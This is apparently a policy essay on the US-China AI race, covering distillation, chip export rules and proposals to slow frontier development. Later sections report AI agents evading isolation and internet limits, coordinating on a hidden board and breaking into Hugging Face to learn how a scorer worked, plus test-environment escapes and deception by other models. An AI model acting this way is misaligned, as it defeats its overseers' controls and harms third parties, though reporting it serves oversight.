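Several researchers think Americans exaggerate the importance of distillation. Beren, who writes a blog on AI research, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that Chinese progress would not slow substantially if American companies cut off access to their models. He says a frontier model's outputs are a good way to start teaching another model to reason, but are far from the main reason for Chinese progress. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*,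 calls the benefits uneven and says they can be massive for a skill that a laboratory has not yet learned to train for itself. He regards most distillation as fairly benign. Kyle Chan told a House committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent, and pointed to original Chinese research that American experts respect.

These views conflict with IFP's less than they seem to. A Chinese laboratory could produce nearly all of its model's ability through its own work and still rely on distillation for half of its catching up, because the last few months of progress account for only a small part of that ability. The real disagreement is over Beren's prediction. If IFP is right, losing access would eventually double the gap, which most people would call a substantial slowdown.

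China has the talent. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees there, and more of them now stay to work. AI Under Heaven credits Chinese laboratories with leading the world in research on model efficiency, such as DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to process and generate text.

However, efficiency narrows the gap only if the leader doesn't benefit equally. Suppose DeepSeek finds a way to get the same result with half the compute and publishes it. American laboratories can use the method too, so the ratio is still 16. For efficiency to explain the small gap, Chinese laboratories would need to make such discoveries faster than American ones or keep them secret. Anson Ho of Epoch AI sees little reason to expect them to be faster. Testing new ideas takes compute, so a laboratory with more of it can run more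 experiments. A shortage gives engineers a stronger motive to look for savings, but they still need experiments to find them.

Dependence on distillation also varies between companies. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that independent laboratories distil because they lack good data, while those inside large technology companies can use data from their parent companies. It adds that Anthropic had not caught any of the large companies distilling, but in September the biggest campaign Anthropic reported was Alibaba's. Alibaba evidently wanted the data even though it may not have needed them.

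By contrast, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, doesn't allow its AI division to distill other companies' models. According to one account, its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the practice to avoid trouble with the White House. LatePost, a Chinese news outlet, reports instead that he thought copying Claude would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but hardly ever pull ahead.

### How American companies are cutting off distillation

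Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect users who are collecting outputs. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers obtain by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Neither self-reported figure measures the effect on Chinese models, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. The effort might cost Anthropic 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times.

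Chinese employees confirm that copying has become harder. SBS's *우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*, a South Korean summary of reporting by The Information, says they find it almost impossible to extract complete reasoning from the best American models and get shallower answers when a question looks suspicious. But hiding a model's reasoning protects its coding skills less well, because customers have to see the code it writes and the actions it takes. Coding is also where Chinese companies appear to have copied most.

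Distillers can also switch to another company's models. As Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to copy, Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A company that protects only its own models may therefore just lead distillers to copy a competitor's.

### The November rule on rented chips

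The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule restricting such rentals on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that the centre will provide more than a set amount of compute to a company headquartered in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how much calculation a group of chips can do. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The 300 servers in Malaysia would have held about 2,400 chips at the usual eight each, or around three times the threshold if they were H100s.

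The rule addresses several obvious workarounds. Regulators add up the computing power of linked data centres, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting its order between them. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers a customer who trains a model on behalf of a Chinese company. If a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, the supplier must assume the rule covers them. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, though US-based companies are exempt if they report monthly.

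Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days to get permission. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that the deadline is 17 February 2027 and that the bureau will judge each request separately. The effect will depend heavily on those decisions.

Reports of delays appeared within days. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. A source told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible and that the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot releases a major model about every six months but expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, and its next flagship may not appear until mid-2027. All of this comes from unnamed people, and a company that is late has reason to blame Washington. Still, Moonshot has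 reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, which it would be unlikely to do just to have an excuse.

Chan told VOA that blocking distillation hurts sooner than cutting off rented chips, because companies use other models' outputs mainly in post-training, when they refine an existing model. Losing rented chips affects pretraining, the long and expensive stage that gives a new flagship model its basic abilities. He expects the gap to widen in the near term.

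DeepSeek's clearest reported delay came earlier and had a different cause. It postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, which officials had encouraged it to use, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025).

### How fast Chinese chips could fill the shortage

Chinese chipmakers have improved since then. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on several measures but still faced major bottlenecks. One is equipment. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and it has not been able to sell them to China since 2019. This limits what SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, can produce.

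Another constraint is the very fast memory that AI chips need, which US rules have barred companies from selling to China since December 2024. Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of its AI chips in 2026 and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest. When the stockpiles run out, Huawei might be able to make more processors than it can equip with memory.

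Chinese chips are also much weaker. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2,000 trillion calculations per second at its lowest precision, while Nvidia's Rubin can do 35,000 to 50,000 trillion. The difference in memory is smaller. Rubin holds twice as much data and moves it about five times as fast. A developer can connect many weak chips in place of a few strong ones, but training then depends on thousands more parts working together for weeks.

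China can become less dependent on Nvidia without matching it. If American chips provide two thirds of China's compute, Chinese chips would have to provide three times as much as they do now to replace them. If China lost every American chip at once and replaced none, the compute ratio between the top American and Chinese laboratories would rise from 16 to 48. By the rule above, the American lead would grow by 3.25 × log₂ 3, or about five months. The actual loss will be smaller and slower, because the November rule doesn't remove chips already in China and lets small rentals continue.

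Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows China's chip industry, told VOA that 2027 will be critical for finding out whether Chinese hardware can support long training runs at close to the leading Western level. Z.ai and DeepSeek are already adapting their work to Huawei's chips, while Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips abroad. Alibaba's chief executive says Chinese chips will eventually support all of its training. If he is right, American controls will have slowed China for a few years and left it with an industry that is harder to restrict.

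### How much of the speed is borrowed

The main estimates of how much distillation narrows the gap fall between three and seven months. IFP's is 6.5. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. The nine-month gap that Tom's Hardware mentioned seems to come from inside DeepSeek. According to one of The Information's sources, somebody there estimated that a complete block would widen the gap from between three and six months to nine, which would mean distillation narrows it by three to six months. This estimate is useful because it comes from inside a Chinese company and is close to those of American analysts who favour or study restrictions, but it reached the public through a single anonymous source.

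All these figures depend on how far behind China would be without help, and that number is less secure than the agreement suggests. A laboratory with less compute can reach the leader's present level once better methods have reduced the compute it needs. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 every year. If it falls by a factor *F* each year and the leader has *R* times as much compute, the follower needs

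12 × log *R* ÷ log *F* months

to reach that level. IFP's 13 months correspond to an *F* of about 13, which would have to include the follower's new chips as well as better methods. The table shows the delay for the ratio between top laboratories and for the smaller ratio between countries.

| Yearly factor *F* | Top laboratories (*R* = 16) | Whole countries (*R* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 13 months | 7.5 months |
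| 16 | 12 months | 7 months |
| 60 | 8 months | 5 months |

The actual gap is six or seven months. In the top left cell, drafting has to account for about half of the expected delay. In the bottom left cell, it has to account for only a month or two, and in the right-hand column it may not account for any.

The left-hand column is the better guide, because individual laboratories, not countries, train frontier models. The factor of 60 is also doubtful. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objects that the result depends heavily on a few models, including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used enormous amounts of compute inefficiently. Later models could match them with far less compute without any great advance in methods. Some of the efficient models may also have benefited from distillation, so a high *F* may partly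 measure drafting. These objections favour IFP's figure but don't confirm it.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they adopt new restrictions. The companies' own restrictions may now show this. If Anthropic really has cut the flow of data by at least 90 per cent, the gap should grow towards a year as Chinese companies replace their current models if IFP is right, and barely change if Beren is right. The November chip rule should also widen the gap, which makes the result harder to interpret. If Zhang's ban holds, comparing ByteDance with Alibaba would be a cleaner test, because both face the same chip controls but ByteDance has given up distilling its rivals' models.

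A reasonable estimate for now is that distillation saves Chinese developers three to six months, though it could well be less. Their dependence on American chips is better established, with those chips supplying about two thirds of their compute. Nobody has credibly estimated how many months they gain from American ideas, and neither hiding models' reasoning nor controlling chips would stop them from learning that an idea works.

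## What would happen if the United States slowed down alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei treats the American lead as time that democracies can use to work on safety. He writes, in a passage that Qian quotes, that if they slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party that have not slowed down "will pull ahead."

Amodei assumes that Chinese developers would keep their present speed. But if they owe three to six months of their position to distilling American models, they could not keep that speed for long once those models stopped improving. Under a one-sided limit, the United States could lose its whole lead or only part of it, depending on how much Chinese developers slowed down.

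### Slowing by as much as the lead

In his earlier essay, Amodei asked for pacing rather than a halt. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first. It proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, pace frontier development, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

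Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*.

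Under this policy, Anthropic is least likely to pause when the race is closest, which is when the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts the most dangerous behaviour. The competitor could be OpenAI as easily as a Chinese company. A law that slowed every American developer equally would remove the worry about domestic competitors, but not the worry about Chinese ones. In his November essay, Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop, however close its competitors were, if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

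### If China slows down too

*America First*, a blog post from August 2026, points out that some people make two popular claims that are in tension. They say that China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down, and also that Chinese companies progress by copying American models. If the second claim is true, the post suggests, slowing American models might be enough to slow the whole world, without a treaty. The post calls this speculation and asks for someone to measure how much of each Chinese release depends on what American companies have made public, which nobody has done.

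The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the present US lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. By the equation given earlier, this implies that Chinese progress would slow to between a third and two thirds of its present pace. The one-year figure is a judgement, not a measurement. If it is right, China would take twice as long to catch up as the six months it would need at its present pace.

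In a December 2026 analysis, ChinaTalk concluded that the United States could slow down and keep its lead more easily than many people think. That strengthens the case for American regulation without an agreement with China. The analysis builds on proposals by the AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of Carnegie and Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought, and sorts such proposals into two scenarios. In one, the government restricts what companies can use for research, such as compute or AI assistance. In the other, companies build as fast as before but hold each new model back longer.

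### Restricting research

The AI Futures Project describes several ways to restrict research. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. A milder rule would reserve 70 per cent of compute for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, whose results companies would have to publish. Publication would discourage cheating, because a company that used its safety compute to make models stronger would fund the work alone while its rivals shared the benefit.

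Another rule would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The forecasters' preferred system would set a maximum level of risk and have independent assessors judge whether each company stays below it. This system would also be the hardest to run.

Restricting compute shortens the lead less than people might expect, because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. The IFP estimate illustrates this. If a 16-fold compute advantage corresponds to a 13-month lead, each halving of that advantage shortens the lead by 3.25 months under the rule given earlier. Without drafting, the American lead would fall to 9.75 months if American companies gave up half their research compute, and to 6.5 months if they gave up three quarters.

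However, China does benefit from following the United States, and the effect of a US slowdown depends on how that benefit changes as the US lead shrinks. The benefit might stay at 6.5 months, or it might always be half the lead that the United States would have from compute alone. Both assumptions fit today's gap equally well.

| American research compute | Advantage over China | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting recovers 6.5 months | Lead if drafting recovers half |
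|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | 0 | 3.25 months |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions of this kind would take away a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. The last column supports that conclusion for both cuts, but the column before it supports it only for halving.

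When the cut is deep, the last column is probably closer to the truth. A company has less to learn from a rival that is only slightly ahead, and nothing to distil from one that is behind. Learning from American companies could therefore help Chinese developers catch up, but not get far ahead. For that they would need more research compute or better methods. A zero in the table means a close race in which American companies still have four times as much compute. Many officials would find even that alarming, but it falls short of the Chinese dominance that Johnson and Trump warn about.

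By the same arithmetic, light rules would shorten the American lead less than heavy ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog post, estimated that the safety laws then under discussion would add about 1 per cent to the cost of training a model, and that likely later demands might add another 1 per cent. A 2 per cent loss of compute would shorten the lead by about three days. The post also cites an estimate that selling advanced chips freely to China could cut the American compute advantage from at least ten times to about two, which by the rule above would shorten the lead by more than seven months.

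The AI Futures Project's 70 and 25 per cent minimums are much more demanding. They leave 5 per cent of compute for making models stronger, and the forecasters assume that safety research would contribute as much progress as another 5 per cent. Counting that contribution, a company that spent half its compute on making models stronger before the law would face a fivefold cut and a delay of about seven and a half months, more than the present lead. The forecasters are confident that aggressive pacing would be good once AI can do all of a company's software engineering, which their median estimates place between 2027 and 2030. Some think starting today would clearly be good, while others think it would make little difference or help slightly. They all favour an immediate trial of something milder, such as a safety minimum of 5 to 20 per cent. For the same company, a 5 per cent minimum taken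 entirely from other research would cause a delay of about two weeks.

### How large the compute advantage really is

All these results assume IFP's ratio of 16, but other estimates are lower. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates the US advantage over China at nine to one, and a leading American laboratory's advantage over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to one. If the laboratory figure is right, an American company that gave up three quarters of its research compute would have less than its Chinese rival.

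China could also pool its compute. In a forecast written before 2026, the AI Futures Project imagined a single Chinese national project with 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, while the leading American company had 15 to 20 per cent. If that company gave up half of its compute, it would have no advantage left. China does not seem to have pooled compute on that scale by late 2026, since VOA describes Chinese developers as still relying on different sources of chips. But an American slowdown might give Beijing a reason to start.

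Parrack nevertheless thinks the United States can slow down without losing its main advantage, which is compute rather than a lead of a few months in research. He estimates that 3.5 times as much compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both sides' models are equally good. A laboratory with that much more compute could match its rival's speed using under 30 per cent of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security or customers. Even if American and Chinese models became equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies as China in its economy and armed forces.

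This argument depends on American companies being free to use the compute they save. A law that made them leave chips idle would waste the advantage, while the AI Futures Project's minimum for customers would preserve it. The argument also depends on China not getting many more chips, so someone who accepts Parrack's case for slowing down has a strong reason to support export controls.

Parrack adds that a steadier pace might be no slower overall. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and a more careful company might have avoided them. This argument could justify a mild limit, but it is much less persuasive for one that causes a delay of three months or more, because avoiding every such setback might not save that much time.

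### Holding finished models back

Delaying releases would not slow American research, so the main effect on China would be that its developers had older models to copy. In a rough example from ChinaTalk, if learning from American models saves Chinese companies about six months, and American companies hold their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the balance between the two countries may hardly change.

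Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model in month 0 and releases it in month 2. Chinese developers match it in month 9, seven months after its release. If they could not learn from the released model at all, they would match it in month 15. Now suppose the government adds six months to the wait before release, moving the release to month 8.

| | American release | Chinese match | Gap between public models | Gap between laboratories |
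|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra delay | month 2 | month 9 | 7 months | 9 months |
| Extra delay, China not slowed | month 8 | month 9 | 1 month | 9 months |
| Extra delay, China slowed by 3 months | month 8 | month 12 | 4 months | 12 months |
| Extra delay, China slowed by 6 months | month 8 | month 15 | 7 months | 15 months |

ChinaTalk's example corresponds to the last row, in which the public gap stays the same and the real one grows. The third row seems more likely, because Chinese developers can also learn from published research and from knowing what is possible, without waiting for a release. They could also steal the unreleased model. But in every row, the American laboratories keep all of their real lead, so a release delay sets them back less in the race than a restriction on research does.

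China slowed down alone in 2023. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie recalls that Chinese companies held models back for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals. He says this "genuinely slowed things down." China still stayed in the race, and two years later its best models were about seven months behind. The comparison with a US slowdown is imperfect, because Chinese companies had a leader to follow when they resumed releasing models, and American companies would not.

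### What if drafting stops working

If American companies succeed in ending distillation, a slowdown in the United States would do less to slow China. ChinaTalk doubts that they will succeed soon. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through overseas proxies, and some also sell their users' questions and the model's answers as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning may not be enough to stop distillation either. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary, and training other models on these reconstructions greatly improved them.

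If the companies did stop rivals from drafting, the United States would have a longer lead and could give up some of it by slowing down. In the first illustration, American companies that gave up three quarters of their research compute would still be 6.5 months ahead of rivals who could not draft. In the second, Chinese developers would match the model in month 15 whether or not the government delayed its release. Ending drafting would therefore weaken the claim in *America First* that a one-sided limit would slow the whole world, but it would also make the limit less of a threat to the American lead.

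The worst case for the United States is that China's own research catches up enough for it to stop depending on American models. An American slowdown would then no longer slow China, and the American lead would already be small. Chinese companies short of chips will find this independence difficult to achieve, but Alibaba and others are working towards it.

### Recursive self-improvement and small leads

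Recursive self-improvement could make a lead of a few months decisive. Amodei believes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. If that continues, a country three months ahead might make as much progress in those months as it used to make in a year. If the United States had used most of its lead for safety work, China could then overtake it before the American government had time to react.

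The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance looked imminent. Under its proposal, assessors would relax the risk limit if China accelerated and tighten it if China adopted similar rules. For this to work, American officials would have to know how good China's unreleased models were. Chinese companies usually release models soon after finishing them, which helps, but the Chinese government could tell them to wait if it wanted to surprise the United States. American companies would also be speeding up under pressure, with the systems that had worried them enough to slow down.

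A limit on automated research deals with the danger more directly. The nine-month rule would restrict American companies most if AI had started to improve itself quickly, so someone who doubts this will happen should expect it to set the United States back very little. The rule would also remove America's advantage in the quality of the AI it uses for research. If American companies keep finished models for two months before release, a model that finished training nine months ago was released seven months ago, so it is about as good as the best Chinese model today. Both countries would then be automating research with equally capable AI, and the one with more compute could run more of it. Parrack's estimate that research would be 1.9 times as fast applies to this situation.

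A stronger reason to doubt that racing would protect a small lead is that American laboratories are not secure against a foreign intelligence service, so China might steal a self-improving system soon after an American company built it. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing research while improving security as fast as possible could leave the United States further ahead when AI surpasses human abilities. This is plausible, but it depends on companies using the time to improve security, and a compute limit alone would not make them do so.

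A one-sided limit would not remove the danger of losing control of AI. In one example, the AI Futures Project supposes a 75 per cent chance that AI irreversibly takes over if companies go at full speed, and about 40 per cent if the United States regulates well while staying ahead of China. These numbers are only illustrative, but they reflect the forecasters' belief that slowing down domestically can gain at most a year or so, far less time than an international agreement could.

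### Researchers, customers and limits that last

Talented researchers might leave for China if American laboratories slowed down. Qian thinks this would matter little in the time a slowdown is likely to last. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have less compute for experiments. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic.

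These figures come from years when American companies were racing ahead, and Qian lists the excitement of working at the frontier among those companies' attractions. A total halt would remove that attraction, but a limit that moved compute into safety research would keep the salaries and most of the interesting problems.

Customers can switch providers more easily than researchers can move abroad. Cheaper Chinese models already threaten to take market share from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. A release delay would make this worse, because the gap between publicly available American and Chinese models could shrink to about a month even if the laboratories stayed nine months apart. Requiring companies to use a minimum amount of their compute to serve customers would instead increase the supply of the models they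 already sell.

ChinaTalk accepts that American companies would lose money but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese ones. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, partly because they give their best models away. An American cloud company can run an open-weight Chinese model and keep the revenue. If customers switched to Chinese models, OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore lose more money than Chinese companies would gain for research.

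A limit that politicians present as temporary might also outlast its purpose. The effect on the United States' lead would depend on how the law defines the limit. If companies may use a fixed percentage of their compute for research, the lead shrinks once, and US research compute then grows again as companies buy more chips. If the law sets a fixed amount of compute, the lead keeps shrinking for as long as China's compute grows. If the United States started with a 16-fold advantage and China's compute doubled every year, the lead would be gone in four years. Congress could reduce the risk of the limit lasting too long by writing an expiry date into the law.

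### The pauses of 2026

American companies stopped some of their work in 2026 without waiting for China. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning intended for deployed products for two weeks, as it announced on 18 August. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

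On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run evaded restrictions on its internet access. The company then said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, and would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India reported this sequence in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* and connected the pause to that incident. The Associated Press connected it to agents that had probed government websites during the summer. Later in September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

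These decisions show that a company will sometimes accept a delay that its rivals do not share. But they are very weak evidence of what a national slowdown would do to the American lead, because most of the pauses covered only part of a company's work and other American companies kept building. If Anthropic had the best American model, as it did on the Artificial Analysis index in November, OpenAI could lose a month without changing the American lead.

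The pauses were also too short to have a measurable effect. Scores on Epoch's index usually rise 14 to 15 points a year, or about 0.6 points in two weeks. Epoch's range for the score of a single Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, was about six points wide. Even if every American company had stopped for those two weeks, the effect would have been too small to detect in the published scores.

The evidence does not show whether the pauses narrowed the gap, or widened it by leaving Chinese companies with less to copy, because other things changed at the same time. American companies were making their models harder to distil, and the November rule on rented chips affected some of the Chinese releases that people would use to measure the gap. Artificial Analysis replaced some of its benchmarks that autumn.

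### How far ahead is far enough

If the size of the lead determines how much the United States can slow down, somebody has to decide how large a lead is enough. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible," which gives them the most room to slow down but no way to decide when to start. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, thought the United States was only six to nine months ahead, "so really, every month counts." But every month would count just as much with a two-year lead, so his argument can't be used to determine when slowing down would become acceptable.

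Qian considers this a psychological problem more than a technical one. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, which worries some Americans even though electricity cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. Evidence can resolve one worry, but another can always replace it, so Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against any limit on speed.

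Waiting for a bigger lead also has risks. NDTV reports that the Trump administration has been wary of harsher measures against China partly because Beijing could restrict exports of rare earths, which American companies need for missiles and drones. American data centres also depend on Chinese components. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. One possible answer comes from a model by Stafford and his co-authors, in which a hostile state that has fallen moderately behind may gamble on technology it does not understand.

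Whether the United States could slow down alone depends on the limit. Its lead would have to cover the time lost to the limit, a margin for error in measuring the gap, and whatever lead the government wants to have afterwards. If the margin is two months and the drafting is of the less favourable kind, halving research compute would require a lead of a little over five months just to stay level, and giving up three quarters would require eight and a half. The present lead of six or seven months is enough for the first cut but not the second. A six-month release delay would not shorten the lead between laboratories, but it could leave American companies only a month ahead in the market.

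These figures would change if IFP has overestimated the compute advantage or if AI starts to improve itself much faster. They also don't show how large a lead the United States should keep at the end. An official who says the country must get further ahead first could still be asked how large a lead would be enough and what limit he or she would then accept.

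## Which dangers a limit in one country reduces

What a limit in one country would prevent depends on where the danger arises. An American rule can prevent an accident in an American laboratory whatever China does. It can only delay criminals from getting a dangerous model, because a Chinese company may later publish one that is just as capable. A rule that slows only American companies does nothing to prevent Chinese dominance and may make it more likely.

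### Accidents in American laboratories

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tests used weaker safeguards than its products have, to find out everything the models could do. OpenAI intended most of the agents to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, left each other messages on an improvised board, and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

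METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, counted about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents could already produce the answers to the test. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

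OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how much the agents were communicating, and the tests resumed. The main attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected. It didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

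OpenAI investigated with the security company CrowdStrike, Hugging Face published its own technical account, and METR and Redwood wrote a 91-page report. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the public depends largely on OpenAI's own account of the warnings it missed in May and June. Forlini adds that OpenAI didn't publish the instructions it had given the agents.

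OpenAI could have fixed all of these problems itself. It already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but it wasn't running that software on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may overstate what the software would have caught at the time, since OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight during the investigation. Still, a team had seen part of the problem six weeks earlier without the software. No Chinese company or official had a part in these failures, and the United States wouldn't need China's agreement to pass a law requiring monitoring during tests, better isolation and clear authority to stop a run.

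Rules like these make American tests safer for as long as they are in force, even after China catches up. The value of a pause, by contrast, depends on what researchers do with the time. Six months is probably enough for repairs like OpenAI's, some of which were in place by late August. Nobody knows whether it is enough to produce models that wouldn't attempt such an attack. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks no laboratory has solved monitoring and alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend) well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

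A similar accident could still happen in China under an American limit. The model that led the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so if Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind, they should be testing models like it from about January or February 2027. Many of these laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on capability instead, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026).

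The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* mentions at least 20 studies and evaluations documenting deception, hidden failures or attempts to get round restrictions by agents built on Chinese models. It reports no evidence that any had escaped its operators' control. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, though it didn't try to attack other companies' websites. The two accounts are compatible only if leaving a test environment doesn't count as escaping control. Nothing on the scale of the Hugging Face attack has come to light in China, perhaps partly because Chinese companies disclose much less.

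The United States can lower this risk a little without an agreement. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that American laboratories might publish their research on alignment and control even if Chinese ones don't reciprocate, since Chinese developers could build it into their open-weight models. Some of this research would be cheap to copy. OpenAI found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym when it ran them with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. A Chinese laboratory could run its own tests in a similar way.

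### Misuse of open-weight models

An American limit reduces criminal misuse only until a Chinese company releases a model with the same ability that is free to download, because criminals can then use that model instead. According to Ding and Anderson, CrowdStrike researchers said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

Britain's AI Security Institute measured that interval for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found the four to seven months given earlier. The institute describes this interval as time for defenders to prepare. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw them, monitor their use or repair weak safeguards in the copies. The copies are also cheap to run. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with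 DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

The kind of limit determines how useful the interval is. Suppose an American company is due to finish a model with a dangerous hacking ability in month 3, a Chinese company will publish an equally capable one in month 9, and determined criminals can get round the American model's safeguards.

| | Defenders get the ability | Criminals get the ability | Defenders' head start |
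|---|---|---|---|
| American model on general sale | month 3 | month 3 | none |
| American model for selected defenders only | month 3 | month 9 | 6 months |
| American training halted from month 0 to month 12 | month 9 | month 9 | none |

Restricted access and a halt keep the ability from criminals for the same six months. But after a halt, defenders would face the new attacks without having practised on a model of that strength. If Chinese developers slowed because they had no new American models to copy, month 9 would become month 10 or later in both rows, but the halt still wouldn't give defenders a head start. Anyone mainly worried about hacking should therefore prefer restricted access to a cap on training.

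Chinese policy could lengthen this delay. In October China's commerce ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of their newest models. If the final rules cover published weights and officials enforce them, criminals might have to wait much longer than half a year for such tools.

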